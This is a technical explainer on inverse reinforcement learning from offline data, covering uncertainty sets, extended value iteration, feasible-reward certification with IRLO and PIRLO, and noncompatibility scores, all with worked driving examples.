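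Step 4 can narrow the range again. With the small L1 ball, the uncertain action is worth between 3.0 and 5.0. Suppose the agent also has an action that is certainly worth 4.5. The state's optimal value is then 5.0 in the best case, where the agent takes the uncertain action, and 4.5 in the worst case, where it takes the certain one. If an expert always takes the uncertain action, the expert's return from this state still ranges from 3.0 to 5.0.

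### Why the ranking is enough

Moving probability δ from a state with value v to a state with value w changes the average value by δ(w − v). Any permitted move to a higher-valued state therefore raises the average, which reaches its maximum when no such move remains. An L1 ball limits the total probability moved, so the observer first moves probability from the lowest-valued state to the highest-valued one, which gains the most per unit.

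The greedy procedure saves work because it doesn't have to check every corner of the set. The extremes of an average always occur at a corner, and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) points out that intervals can produce exponentially many corners. With 21 next states, each allowed a probability between 1/42 and 1/14, there are 3,879,876 corners. The procedure finds the right one by sorting 21 numbers.

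The ranking also explains why the extreme models change with the reward. Suppose a second reward makes the same three next states worth 0, 4 and 10. With the small L1 ball, the action is now worth between 4.0 and 6.0. The probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which were the worst for the first reward, give 6.0 and are the best for the second. No single environment is the worst for both, so an engineer cannot test every reward in one pessimistic simulator. Each candidate reward needs its own two passes, although the observer can skip a few because some changes, such as doubling a reward, leave every ranking the same.

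The worst model for a fixed policy also depends on the policy, as Grand-Clément stresses. Suppose one possible next state always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 or 0 depending on the agent's action there. The worst model has the lowest probability of reaching the second state if the policy earns 1 there, and the highest if it earns 0.

Greedy shifting in an L1 ball can move probability to a valuable state that the action has never reached. If the example had a fourth state worth 50 with an observed frequency of zero, the best case would move 0.1 there, and the action's highest value would rise from 5.0 to 9.0. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes unwanted exploration to this lack of restriction and replaces the step with one that limits which next states may receive extra probability, while keeping the result nearly as optimistic.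 This limit suits exploration, but an observer who wants to certify a reward should be more careful, because excluding a transition that the data do not rule out may make the bound too low.

### Rectangular sets

The pass picks the probabilities for each state, action and stage separately. This is valid only if every combination of these picks is itself a model in the consistent set, a property called rectangularity. L1 balls, intervals and the free set for untried actions all have this property.

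For a rectangular set, the pass is exact. All models give the same values at the last stage, since only rewards matter there. One stage earlier, no allowed model can give an action a higher average next-state value than the greedy choice does. Higher next-state values can only raise an average, so the same inequality holds at every earlier stage, and no model in the set exceeds the computed value. Because the set is rectangular, the recorded probabilities form a single model in the set that reaches the computed value in every state at once. The worst case works the same way with the inequalities reversed.

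The lowest value of a reward depends on two choices, a model and a policy, and in principle their order matters. The observer chooses the model first, looking for the one where the best return an agent could achieve, knowing the model, is lowest. A cautious planner chooses the policy first and then faces the model that is worst for that policy. The planner can never do better than the agent that knows the model, and may do worse.

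Suppose exactly one of two streets is open, and reaching the far end gives a reward of 1. An agent who knows which street is open takes it and gets 1 under either model. An agent who must choose without knowing gets 0 in the worst case by always taking the same street, or 1/2 in expectation by tossing a coin. The consistent set links the outcomes of the two actions, since one street is open exactly when the other is closed. Removing this constraint gives a rectangular set, which also contains the model with both streets closed. The worst-case reward is then 0, whether or not the agent knows the model before choosing.

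Grand-Clément proves that this holds for every rectangular set that includes its boundary. The worst probabilities for an action are those that minimise that action's Q-value, and they are the same whether or not the agent takes the action, so choosing the model after seeing the policy brings no advantage. In the best case, the order in which the policy and model are chosen never matters, even without rectangularity, because both choices are maximisations. With a rectangular set, the best-case problem is an ordinary decision process in which each "action" pairs a real action with one of its allowed distributions.

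In the street example, this convenience comes from admitting a model that the observer knew to be impossible.

### When the probabilities depend on each other

Some knowledge links the probabilities of different actions, so it cannot be expressed one action at a time. Suppose a driver ends up on street A or street B with equal chance, and a movable barrier always blocks exactly one of them. Street A reaches the shortcut with an unknown probability p, and street B with probability 1 − p. If reaching the shortcut gives a reward of 1, the driver's expected return is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is 1/2 whatever p is. A stage-by-stage pass chooses p separately for each street. In the worst case it uses p = 0 on street A and p = 1 on street B, and in the best case the reverse, so it gives a range from 0 to 1 even though the expected return is always 1/2.

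Choosing the model separately at each stage still gives valid bounds. It amounts to replacing the set of models with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so the true value stays inside the range. An observer who ignores ties between stages may leave undecided a reward that a better analysis could settle, but will not certify a wrong reward for that reason.

This defect arises in two common situations. In the first, the observer knows that the dynamics are the same at every stage. Suppose every action leads to state X with probability q and otherwise to Y, where X gives a reward of 1 at the second stage and Y gives a reward of 1 at the third. The expected return is q + (1 − q) = 1 for any fixed q, but a pass that may change q between stages gives a range from 0 to 2. In the second, the set is an ensemble of neural networks, each a complete model. Choosing the most favourable network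 separately for each state and action creates hybrids that no network in the ensemble represents. With only five or ten networks, the observer can instead solve each model in turn and take the highest and lowest results.

Grand-Clément also gives a converse. Stage-by-stage choice gives the correct worst case for every reward, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is rectangular after all mixtures of its members are added. (A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies the reward at each successive step, so later rewards count for less.) The theorem covers rewards that may depend on the next state. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, like those in the formulas above, several kinds of tied set remain manageable.

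In general, however, ties between states make the problem hard even when the policy is fixed. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip along the links of a network can visit every node exactly once. Each node becomes a state. The starting state gives a reward of 1 and every other state gives 0, over an endless discounted horizon. The set contains all models that allow moves only along links and in which the probabilities of entering any given state add up to one, a condition that ties the states together. The worst model for the agent delays its returns to the start as long as possible, and with n states the average delay is at most n steps. A model can make every return take exactly n steps only if the network has the required round trip. Computing the worst-case discounted reward would therefore solve a problem for which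 nobody knows an efficient general method.

### From interval value iteration to current solvers

According to Grand-Clément, robust planning with rectangular sets goes back to 1973. Dean, Givan and Leach introduced the interval version in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (1997). They started with a fully known decision process that was too large to solve, merged states that behaved alike into blocks, and described each block by the lowest and highest transition probabilities among its states.

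Dean and colleagues used an infinite horizon, so there was no last stage to start from. The ranking of the states and the extreme model depend on each other. Interval value iteration handles this by ranking the states by their current estimated values, choosing the extreme model for that ranking, performing one ordinary update in that model, and repeating. Dean and colleagues state that the estimates converge to the true bounds, and that a single pessimistic model gives the lowest optimal value in every state at once. Their experiments covered only toy problems, and they described the results as "of questionable value".

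*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, 2008) uses the best case to guide exploration. Its algorithm, UCRL2, starts with no knowledge of the environment. It repeatedly builds a set of plausible models from its counts, finds the best-case model by extended value iteration, and follows the best policy for that model until it has enough new data to update the set. The agent does well if the environment is as good as the best-case model, and otherwise it collects data on the transitions that looked too good. With S states and A actions, the reward lost over T steps, compared with always acting optimally, grows at most like DS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. D is the diameter, the average number of steps it takes to get between the two states that are hardest to connect.

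The diameter D appears because it limits how large the best case can become. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats extended value iteration as planning in an "extended" process where the agent also chooses the transition probabilities. If the true model is in the set, the agent can choose the true probabilities and travel from a poor state to a good one in about D steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimistic values of two states can therefore differ by at most D, but this bound fails if the set excludes the true model.

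*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a version for a fixed number of stages. Before each episode, it selects the transition model with the highest optimal value from the starting state. When the reward is known, this is the best-case model defined here. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) derives the optimistic updates from the pessimistic ones by replacing a minimum with a maximum. Faster methods for robust planning can therefore often be used for the best case too.

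Later exploration algorithms mostly changed the set and kept the backward calculation. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* uses a separate interval for each transition, partly because an L1 bound needs an upper limit on how many next states an action can have. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) also bounds transitions individually. It proves that a modified extended value iteration converges for the new set, and it reduces the growth of the loss by a factor of √(DS), to √(DSAT). In an environment with 100 states and a diameter of 100, that factor is 100.

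Exploration algorithms can also work without extreme models. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Discrete and Continuous Average Reward MDPs* adds a suitable bonus to the rewards and obtains the same guarantee as an earlier algorithm that used extended value iteration, with less computation. I don't expect this method to help someone testing a reward, because a bonus large enough to encourage exploration inflates the values, and the inflated values may not match those of any model in the consistent set.

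By 2026, interval solvers can handle much more complex objectives than total reward. Bahmani and colleagues compute the worst-case probability of satisfying a temporal specification, such as "always return to the charging station eventually". They use either value iteration, which is slightly imprecise, or strategy improvement, which is exact but takes slightly more computation. Strategy improvement keeps a complete choice of transition probabilities and improves it in each round by solving a small linear program.

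### What a pass costs

For S states, A actions and H stages, the observer sorts the states once per stage, since every action uses the same ranking, and then runs through at most S next states for each state and action. Apart from the sorting, this takes about S²A operations per stage, the same order as ordinary value iteration. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 stages, the total is about a billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. The total is much smaller when each action has only a few possible next states.

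Mathiesen and colleagues timed their package IntervalMDP.jl against two older programs, PRISM and bmdp-tool, on much larger models. The task was a worst-case reachability problem over 200 stages, and the largest of the 35 models had tens of millions of transitions. For that model, bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds on a desktop computer, PRISM took 1,235, and IntervalMDP.jl took 372. On a modest graphics card, IntervalMDP.jl took 30 seconds. The package can hand out probability from the top of a ranking without processing the states in sequence, because a state's share depends only on how much room the states above it have. It computes running totals of that room in parallel, and then all the shares at once.

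Continuous actions make the computation harder. The greedy step still handles the probabilities, but the maximum over actions becomes a separate optimisation problem in every state and every round. Jafarpour and Coogan replace this problem with a relaxed one that is easier to solve. The relaxed problem's optimal value is an upper bound on the original's, but the resulting bound is looser.

### When to stop

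When the number of stages is fixed at H, the pass ends after H rounds and the result is exact, apart from rounding. Lazzati and colleagues define their sets of rewards in this finite-horizon setting.

When there is no last stage, the observer has to decide when to stop, and a small change between rounds does not by itself mean that the values are nearly right. For discounted rewards, Grand-Clément shows that the values are within ε of the correct values if the last round changed them by at most ε(1 − γ) in every state. If the first round changes no value by more than 1, reaching an accuracy of 0.001 takes at most 199 rounds with γ = 0.95 and at most 1,152 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, omitting the factor 1 − γ and stopping at a change of 0.001 could leave an error of 0.1.

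The worst-case model can be less accurate than the values used to find it. If the values for a fixed policy are accurate to within ε, the policy's value under the resulting model can exceed the true minimum by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is almost 0.2. An observer who needs only a bound can use the computed values and allow for an error of ε, but one who wants to inspect the worst-case model should run the iteration for longer.

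Exploration algorithms can stop planning early with little loss because the resulting error shrinks as the agent gathers data. According to *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023), UCRL2's stopping rule ensures that after t steps the chosen policy's average reward is within r_max/√t of the best in the set, where r_max is the largest reward. If r_max is 1, the gap is at most 0.01 after 10,000 steps. *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (2019) calls the corresponding term a planning error, accepted to save computation. An observer using the same code to bound a reward would have to add this error to the bound.

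Value iteration can stop much too early on undiscounted problems with an infinite horizon. Suppose an agent has a one in ten million chance of reaching its goal at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Its true probability of eventually reaching the goal is 1, but value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 and raises it by only one ten-millionth in the first round. A program that stops when the change falls below one millionth would stop after that round and return almost zero. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, find that both PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl use unsound stopping rules of this kind for such problems.

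Their own algorithms give a guaranteed margin of error at any point in the calculation, for both total and long-run average rewards. They treat the choice of model as a second player's move in a game, without constructing the whole game, which could take exponential space for interval sets. The prototype solves problems with a million states in under a minute. It also handles sets with curved boundaries, such as balls defined by squared differences.

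The fast version of the guarantee generally assumes that the observer knows which next states are possible and is unsure only of their probabilities. Confidence sets built from finite data alone do not meet this assumption, because they leave unseen transitions possible. For intervals and L1 balls that allow a probability of zero, Meggendorfer and colleagues offer an efficient certified method when the agent maximises total reward. For long-run averages, the options are a fast method without a certificate and a slower one that builds the game explicitly. Zero probabilities also matter for the temporal specifications of Bahmani and colleagues. If every possible transition has a lower bound above zero, no choice of model can remove a transition, and much of the analysis reduces to that of an ordinary decision process. Otherwise, the worst-case model can remove transitions, and verification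 requires the more complex methods used for games.

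## Testing whether a reward is certainly, possibly or not compatible

To test whether a reward fits the expert, the observer has to compare the action the expert took in each visited state with the actions the expert could have taken instead, in every consistent model, because the range of values from the two backward passes is not enough to show this. The expert's choices may be optimal in all of these models, in some of them or in none.

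### Every model, or at least one

Write 𝒞 for the consistent set and ℛ(p′) for the rewards that make the expert optimal under a model p′. Lazzati and colleagues define the sub-feasible set as an intersection and the super-feasible set as a union:

$$\mathcal R^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p' \in \mathcal C} \mathcal R(p'), \qquad \mathcal R^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p' \in \mathcal C} \mathcal R(p')$$

If the true model is in 𝒞, a reward in the sub-feasible set is certainly compatible and a reward outside the super-feasible set is certainly not. A reward in the super-feasible set but not the sub-feasible set is undecided. With unlimited data on every action in every state, 𝒞 shrinks to the true model and both sets equal the true feasible set, so no reward is undecided.

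Under any one model, a reward is compatible if, in every state the expert visits, no rejected action has a higher Q-value than the expert's action. To calculate a rejected action's Q-value, the observer assumes that the agent takes the best available action while it is off the expert's path and copies the expert whenever it is back on it. The reward is certainly compatible if the comparison with every rejected action holds in every model, and not compatible if the same comparison fails in every model.

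### Why the strict test uses the best case

With unlimited data, the Q-value of the expert's own action is the same in every consistent model, because the data cover that action and it leads only to other states on the expert's path, where the data also cover the expert's actions. Only the rejected actions can have different values in different models.

A reward is therefore hardest to reconcile with the demonstrations under the model that gives the rejected actions their highest possible Q-values. The strict test, for membership of the sub-feasible set, uses these values, while the lenient test, for membership of the super-feasible set, uses the lowest possible ones.

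To be cautious about calling a reward compatible, an observer has to assume that the untried side street leads straight to the shortcut, since that would make the expert's choice to stay on the ring road a mistake. This is easy to get backwards because caution in planning means assuming the worst, so a cautious driver who has never tried the side street treats it as a dead end. With the pessimistic model, the strict test would accept far too many rewards. If q could be anything from 0.06 to 0.54, it would accept a reward with c = 0.1, although the expert would be wrong to stay on the ring road under most of those values.

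In the two-stage example, where a1 is worth c and a2 is worth q, the two thresholds for c are the highest and lowest values that q can take. More data on a2 narrow the gap between them, as the table shows for the L1 ball with an error probability of 0.05.

| Data on a2 | Certainly compatible | Undecided | Certainly not compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried | c ≥ 1 | 0 ≤ c < 1 | c < 0 |
| 30 of 100 trials reach s2 | c ≥ 0.54 | 0.06 ≤ c < 0.54 | c < 0.06 |
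| 3,000 of 10,000 trials reach s2 | c ≥ 0.33 | 0.27 ≤ c < 0.33 | c < 0.27 |
| Unlimited trials, q = 0.3 | c ≥ 0.3 | none | c < 0.3 |

In the middle two rows, "certainly" means that the method is right with probability at least 0.95.

### Building the two extreme models

For unlimited data, Lazzati and colleagues write out the best-case and worst-case models, starting from the last stage. Both models use the true transition probabilities for actions the data cover. For other actions, the best-case model sends the agent to the best next state and the worst-case model sends it to the worst. In both models, the agent follows the expert on the expert's path and takes its best action everywhere else.

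Adding a third stage lets the example illustrate both rules. Suppose we know from unlimited data that a2 leads to s2 with probability 0.4. A driver in s2 has two options. One leads to the destination half the time, and nobody has ever tried the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the destination by the last stage, c for taking a1, and 0 for everything else. A driver who goes to s1 is known to miss the destination, whatever they do there.

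In the best-case model, the untried option always leads to the destination, so s2 is worth 1 and a2 is worth 0.4. In the worst-case model, it never does, but the driver can take the other option, which works half the time, so s2 is still worth 0.5 and a2 is worth 0.2. The observer can certify the reward if c is at least 0.4 and exclude it if c is below 0.2.

Because the consistent set is rectangular, the observer can use the same model for every comparison in a test. This means making one comparison per rejected action instead of checking infinitely many models.

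### What certification leaves open

A certified reward may not be the expert's real reward. The constant reward always passes the strict test, so the sub-feasible set is never empty. A reward that assigns 0 to the expert's recorded actions and −1 to everything else also always passes, although it only describes the behaviour and doesn't explain it.

Certification also does not determine what an agent would do away from the expert's path. The best action in s2 may differ between two consistent models, so a certified reward may lead to different behaviour there under each. Lazzati and colleagues accept this because they define compatibility by the return alone. Some of the rewards they certify would not be feasible under the older definition.

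The definitions assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state and stage. If the expert sometimes played a1 and sometimes a2, both would have to be optimal, so c would have to equal q exactly. When q can lie anywhere between 0.06 and 0.54, no value of c equals q in every model. A strict test for such an expert would therefore certify few rewards other than those for which the uncertain transition makes no difference.

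The expert also has to be optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops this requirement and builds a feasible set from several suboptimal demonstrators. It proves that the set shrinks monotonically as demonstrations accumulate, and gives an offline algorithm for problems too large for a table of states. Its experiments cover a grid world and fine-tuning a language model.

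### Why no tighter bounds are learnable

When a2 is untried, a cleverer analysis of the same data cannot reliably certify or exclude more rewards. Suppose a method certifies every reward with c of at least 0.9. An environment with q = 0.95 produces the same recordings, so the method would wrongly certify a reward with c = 0.92 there. Similarly, a method that excludes every reward with c below 0.1 would wrongly exclude a reward with c = 0.05 in an environment with q = 0, which also produces the same recordings.

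Lazzati and colleagues' Theorem C.2 generalises both cases. A larger inner bound fails because some model that makes the extra reward incompatible would produce the same data. An outer bound that leaves out a reward in the super-feasible set fails because that reward is compatible under some model.

The theorem holds even if the observer knows the expert's action in every state, so only information about the missing transitions could tighten the bounds.

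To be the tightest *learnable* bounds, the two sets must themselves be learnable, meaning that a finite number of trajectories is enough to estimate them within any chosen distance of the true sets, with any chosen probability below one. Lazzati and colleagues prove that both sets are learnable using an algorithm called IRLO.

### IRLO

IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) takes the expert's trajectories and the behavioural data, and proceeds as follows.

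1. List every state that occurs at each stage of the expert's trajectories.
2. For each of these, store the action the expert took. One trajectory is enough, since the expert is assumed never to vary.
3. List every combination of state, action and stage in the behavioural data.
4. Count how often each combination occurs and how often each next state follows it.
5. Divide the second count by the first to estimate the transition probabilities.
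6. Treat these estimates as exact, leave the probabilities for all other combinations free, and form the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets.

The sets are infinite, so a program cannot list every reward in them. IRLO instead provides a membership checker, which takes a candidate reward and returns whether it belongs to each set. The checker uses extended value iteration to find the highest and lowest Q-value of every action across the allowed models, then compares the expert's action with each alternative in each state the expert visited.

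The analysis assumes that, in every state the expert reaches, the second policy sometimes takes the expert's action. Otherwise the behavioural data might contain nothing about the expert's own transitions. If the data fail this condition, an observer can pool the two datasets to estimate the transition probabilities, but this complicates the proofs. A single dataset can also suffice if it records what the expert would have done at each step, as when a driving instructor names the correct turn at every junction while the pupil drives wherever they like. This takes somewhat more trajectories, because every transition that the expert's actions can produce must occur at least once in the pupil's trips.

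IRLO's weakness is that step 6 can give a firm answer based on almost no evidence. Before anyone has tried a2, IRLO correctly leaves every c from 0 up to 1 undecided. If a single trial then ends in s1, the estimated probability is 0, and IRLO certifies all of those rewards. If the trial ends in s2, the estimate is 1, and IRLO excludes them all.

### Inclusion monotonicity and PIRLO

Lazzati and colleagues call an algorithm inclusion monotonic if its estimated sets bracket the true feasible set ℛ with high probability:

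$$\Pr\left(\widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cap} \subseteq \mathcal R \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal R}^{\cup}\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

The estimated inner set must then contain only compatible rewards, and the estimated outer set must contain all of them. Both conditions must hold at the sample size the observer has. A certified reward therefore makes the expert exactly optimal, even when data are scarce and the estimated sets are far from the best possible ones.

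IRLO nearly always fails this requirement in the two-stage example. Once the data cover every action, its inner and outer sets are the same, with a single threshold at the observed frequency, so both inclusions hold only if that frequency is exactly q. With q = 0.35, this happens in about 8 per cent of datasets with 100 trials of a2 and about 0.8 per cent of those with 10,000, although the errors get smaller with more data.

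PIRLO, the pessimistic version, keeps steps 1 to 5 but replaces step 6 with the intersection and the union over every model that lies within the L1 balls and is consistent with the expert's recordings. Both inclusions hold if the true model is among these models and the expert's recordings are complete.

PIRLO gives the rejected actions their best case when it certifies a reward, so its name can mislead. Its pessimism concerns the observer's own conclusions. It keeps a reward in the inner set only if the data clearly support it, and removes a reward from the outer set only if the data clearly rule it out. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) had used pessimism differently, by keeping each estimated reward at or below its target value at every point. According to Lazzati and colleagues, when coverage is partial, the resulting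 rewards make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the second policy is close enough to the expert's.

To keep its guarantee, PIRLO leaves some rewards undecided, sometimes more than necessary. With q = 0.3 and 100 trials of a2, the L1 ball misses the true probability in fewer than one dataset in a million, although the observer allowed an error rate of 5 per cent. PIRLO's published guarantees are for the L1 ball, but the argument for the two inclusions requires only a set that contains the true model with the promised probability, so a narrower set that meets this condition would also work.

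### Letting each side use its own model

With finite data, the value of the expert's action is also uncertain, which makes the exact test much harder. To certify a reward, the observer must rule out every model in which a rejected action has a higher value than the expert's. Both Q-values must come from the same model, so the observer has to maximise the difference between them.

A backward pass cannot perform this test in general. Suppose the expert's action leads to a state X with probability x, the rejected action leads there with probability y, and X has an uncertain value v. The difference between the two Q-values contains the product (y − x)v, so raising v favours the rejected action if y is larger than x and the expert's action if y is smaller. The observer needs to know x and y to choose v, but they belong to an earlier stage that the pass has not yet reached. Lazzati and colleagues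 note that the exact test amounts to a bilinear program, an optimisation problem in which unknowns multiply each other, and that such problems are difficult in general.

PIRLO avoids the difficulty by letting each side of the comparison use its own model. Write Q⁺ and Q⁻ for the highest and lowest Q-values in the set, and a^E for the expert's action. In every state and stage that the expert visits, and for every other action a, the relaxed tests are

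$$\text{certify: } Q^-_h(s,a^E) \ge Q^+_h(s,a), \qquad \text{keep as possible: } Q^+_h(s,a^E) \ge Q^-_h(s,a)$$

Two ordinary backward passes now supply all the numbers.

The relaxation is safe because the relaxed inner set is no larger than the exact one and the relaxed outer set is no smaller. If the expert's action at its worst is at least as good as the alternative at its best, it is at least as good in every model. If the expert is optimal in some model, that model is enough for the lenient test to pass.

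PIRLO can fail to certify a reward that is compatible in every model when both actions depend on the same uncertain quantity. Suppose the ring road and the side street both end at one bridge, from which the rest of the trip is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the traffic. The expert takes the ring road, which gives an immediate reward of 0.1, while the side street gives none. The ring road is better by 0.1 in any traffic, so the expert is optimal in every model. But PIRLO compares the ring road in heavy traffic, worth 0.5, with the side street in light traffic, worth 0.6, so it does not certify the reward.

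The lenient test has the same flaw. If the expert's ring road has a reward of −0.1 instead, it is worse than the side street in every model, and an exact test would exclude the reward. PIRLO keeps the reward as possible because it compares 0.5 for the ring road in light traffic with 0.4 for the side street in heavy traffic. In this example, PIRLO can certify a reward only if it gives the ring road at least 0.2 more than the side street, and exclude one only if it gives the ring road over 0.2 less, while an exact test would also decide every case in between.

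"Undecided" can therefore mean either that the data allow both answers or that the test is too coarse. An observer can often tell which by searching for examples among the models consistent with the data. The estimated model from step 5 is a natural place to start. If the expert is optimal in one consistent model and not in another, the data allow both answers. If a search through many consistent models finds only one of the two answers, the relaxation is a likely cause, and solving the bilinear program may be worth the effort.

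In the original two-stage example, the relaxation loses nothing, because the expert's action always leads to s1. The action is therefore worth exactly c in every model, and there is no shared uncertainty to count twice. The loss grows with the uncertainty about the expert's future, which tends to be largest early in a long task.

### How many trajectories the estimates need

To state how fast the estimated sets approach the true ones, Lazzati and colleagues need a distance between sets of rewards. They start with a distance between two rewards, which adds up their differences over the stages and divides by the largest absolute value of either reward. Without that division, multiplying both rewards by 1,000 would make the distance 1,000 times larger without changing which policies are optimal. The distance weights the difference for each action the data cover by how often the second policy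 takes that action, and uses the largest difference for actions the data don't cover.

Two sets are within ε of each other if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other at a distance of at most ε (this is the Hausdorff distance). For IRLO, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of behavioural trajectories that suffices is of order

$$\frac{H^3 Z \ln\frac1\delta}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta + M\right) + \frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

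ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. As before, Z is the number of covered combinations of state, action and stage, and M is the largest number of states that the second policy reaches at one stage. The probability of the rarest covered combination is ρ. The second term is the number of trajectories it takes to see every covered combination at least once. Since Z can itself grow in proportion to H, the first term can grow with the fourth power of the horizon.

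The number of expert trajectories required does not depend on ε. The observer needs enough of them to see every state the expert reaches. After that, more trajectories from the same expert do not improve the policy estimate.

PIRLO needs the same number of behavioural trajectories plus a further term of order

$$\frac{H^6 \ln\frac1\delta}{\rho_E\,\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta + M\right)$$

where ρ_E is the probability with which the second policy visits the least visited step of the expert's path. Doubling the horizon multiplies this term by 64, while halving ε multiplies it by 4. With H = 10, Z = 200 and ρ_E = 0.1, it is 50 times as large as the first term of IRLO's bound, if the hidden constants are similar.

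The sixth power of H comes from the relaxed test. An error of b in the transition probabilities at one step of the expert's path can change the value of the later steps by about Hb, since up to H rewards remain. The two sides of the test may use different models at every step, so these errors can add up to about H²b over H steps. The distance between rewards sums over H stages, which gives H³b. Because b is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, the number of visits needed to keep H³b below ε is proportional to H⁶/ε². IRLO has no such term because it uses the same estimated probabilities for both sides.

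Stricter measures of error make the bounds larger. If the rewards must be close everywhere, however rarely the second policy goes there, the first term becomes proportional to H⁴/ρ and so depends on the rarest covered combination. If matching rewards must also agree exactly wherever there are no data, the bound for PIRLO's extra term rises from H⁶ to H⁸. Closeness everywhere is useful in practice because an agent that optimises a reward within ε of the true one, in this stricter sense, loses at most 2ε of value, in units of the largest reward. This helps only an observer who has picked the right counterpart, which the bounds on the sets do not identify.

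I would not use any of these formulas to plan data collection. In the two-stage example, the inequality behind PIRLO's bound with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.05 requires about 4.6 million visits to the expert's action. But that action needs hardly any data because its only outcome is s1, and 10,000 trials of a2 already put both thresholds within about 0.03 of the observed frequency. Running the checker on the rewards of interest and seeing which remain undecided is a much better guide.

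It is also not known whether the sixth power is necessary. For an observer who can sample any action in any state, Metelli and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed in 2023. Lazzati and colleagues prove only upper bounds for fixed datasets and leave the lower bounds to future work. Some of the extra samples PIRLO needs may be due to the relaxation or to how they analyse it, since they also derive a tighter bound for the outer set when they estimate it without the relaxation.

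## Scoring how far a reward is from explaining the behaviour

A reward belongs to the feasible set only if the expert is exactly optimal under it, so membership doesn't distinguish rewards that narrowly fail this test from those that fail it badly. If the observer knows that q is 0.3, for example, rewards with c = 0.299 and c = −1 both lie outside the set, but by staying on the ring road the expert loses 0.001 under the first and 1.3 under the second. Few experts are perfect and few hand-written rewards are exact, so the size of the loss is usually more useful than knowing whether a reward is in the set.

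### Noncompatibility

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, measure this loss with a score called noncompatibility, which is the best achievable return under a reward minus the expert's return under it:

$$\overline{C}(r) = J^*(r;p) - J(\pi^E; r, p)$$

A reward has a score of zero if and only if it is in the feasible set. With H stages and rewards between −1 and 1, the score is at most 2H.

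Their example is an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and always eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup. Another gives −1 for the muffin and the cake, and 1 for the soup. Neither is in the feasible set, but the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 2. A third candidate gives 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup. It also scores 0.01, although an agent trained on it would eat soup. The demonstrations don't show how the expert ranks cake and soup, so no score based only on the demonstrations could separate the first candidate from the third.

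Scores are comparable only between rewards on the same scale. Doubling a reward doubles its score without changing which policies are optimal, and dividing a bad reward by 1,000 brings its score under almost any threshold. Lazzati and colleagues, in *Reward Compatibility*, consider using the ratio of the expert's return to the best return instead of the difference between them. Rescaling the reward doesn't affect the ratio, but adding a constant to the reward does, even though it leaves the difference unchanged. They keep the difference because it is easier to analyse and most of the literature uses it.

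### The best and worst scores

The observer can estimate the expert's return without a transition model, by averaging the total reward along the expert's trajectories. The best achievable return is the part that depends on unseen transitions. Replacing it with its lowest and highest values over the consistent set 𝒞 gives the two extremes of the score:

$$\overline{C}^{\,b}(r) = \min_{p' \in \mathcal C} J^*(r;p') - J(\pi^E;r,p), \qquad \overline{C}^{\,w}(r) = \max_{p' \in \mathcal C} J^*(r;p') - J(\pi^E;r,p)$$

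Lazzati and colleagues call these the best and worst noncompatibility. The best noncompatibility comes from the worst-case model, in which even an optimal agent earns little and the expert looks good by comparison, and the worst comes from the best-case model.

Suppose a2 has never been tried and c = 0.2, so the expert's return is 0.2. If q = 0, a2 yields nothing, so the best achievable return is also 0.2 and the score is 0. If q = 1, a2 yields 1 and the score is 0.8. The noncompatibility score therefore lies between 0 and 0.8. The yes-or-no tests also leave a reward with c = 0.9 undecided, but its score is at most 0.1, so using it to describe the expert is much less risky.

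A reward with a worst score of zero is compatible in every consistent model, so these rewards form the sub-feasible set. Rewards with a best score of zero form the super-feasible set, which is larger. *Reward Compatibility* prints this inclusion in reverse, placing the rewards with a best score of zero inside the true feasible set and that set inside the rewards with a worst score of zero. The reward with c = 0.2 is a counterexample, since its best score is zero but it is incompatible if q = 1. A programmer who followed the misprinted line would certify rewards that are compatible in only some consistent models. Later in the same section, the paper correctly identifies the rewards with a worst score of zero as the sub-feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues also had the right order in their earlier work on offline data.

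### CATY-OFF-IRL

CATY-OFF-IRL (CompATibility for OFFline IRL) estimates both scores from the two datasets.

1. Average the total reward along the expert's trajectories.
2. List the combinations of state, action and stage that occur in the behavioural data, and compute how often each next state follows them.
3. Run extended value iteration twice to get the lowest and highest optimal return. Both passes use the observed frequencies where there are any, and leave all other transitions free.
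4. Subtract the expert's average from each optimal return.
5. Compare both scores with a threshold, and return one yes-or-no answer for each.

Like IRLO, the algorithm treats the observed frequencies as exact. If a2 has reached s2 in 30 of 100 trials and c = 0.2, the best and worst scores are both 0.1, even though the true q may differ from 0.3. To allow for sampling error, an observer can run the same two passes over the L1 ball, where q lies between 0.06 and 0.54, which gives a score between 0 and 0.34.

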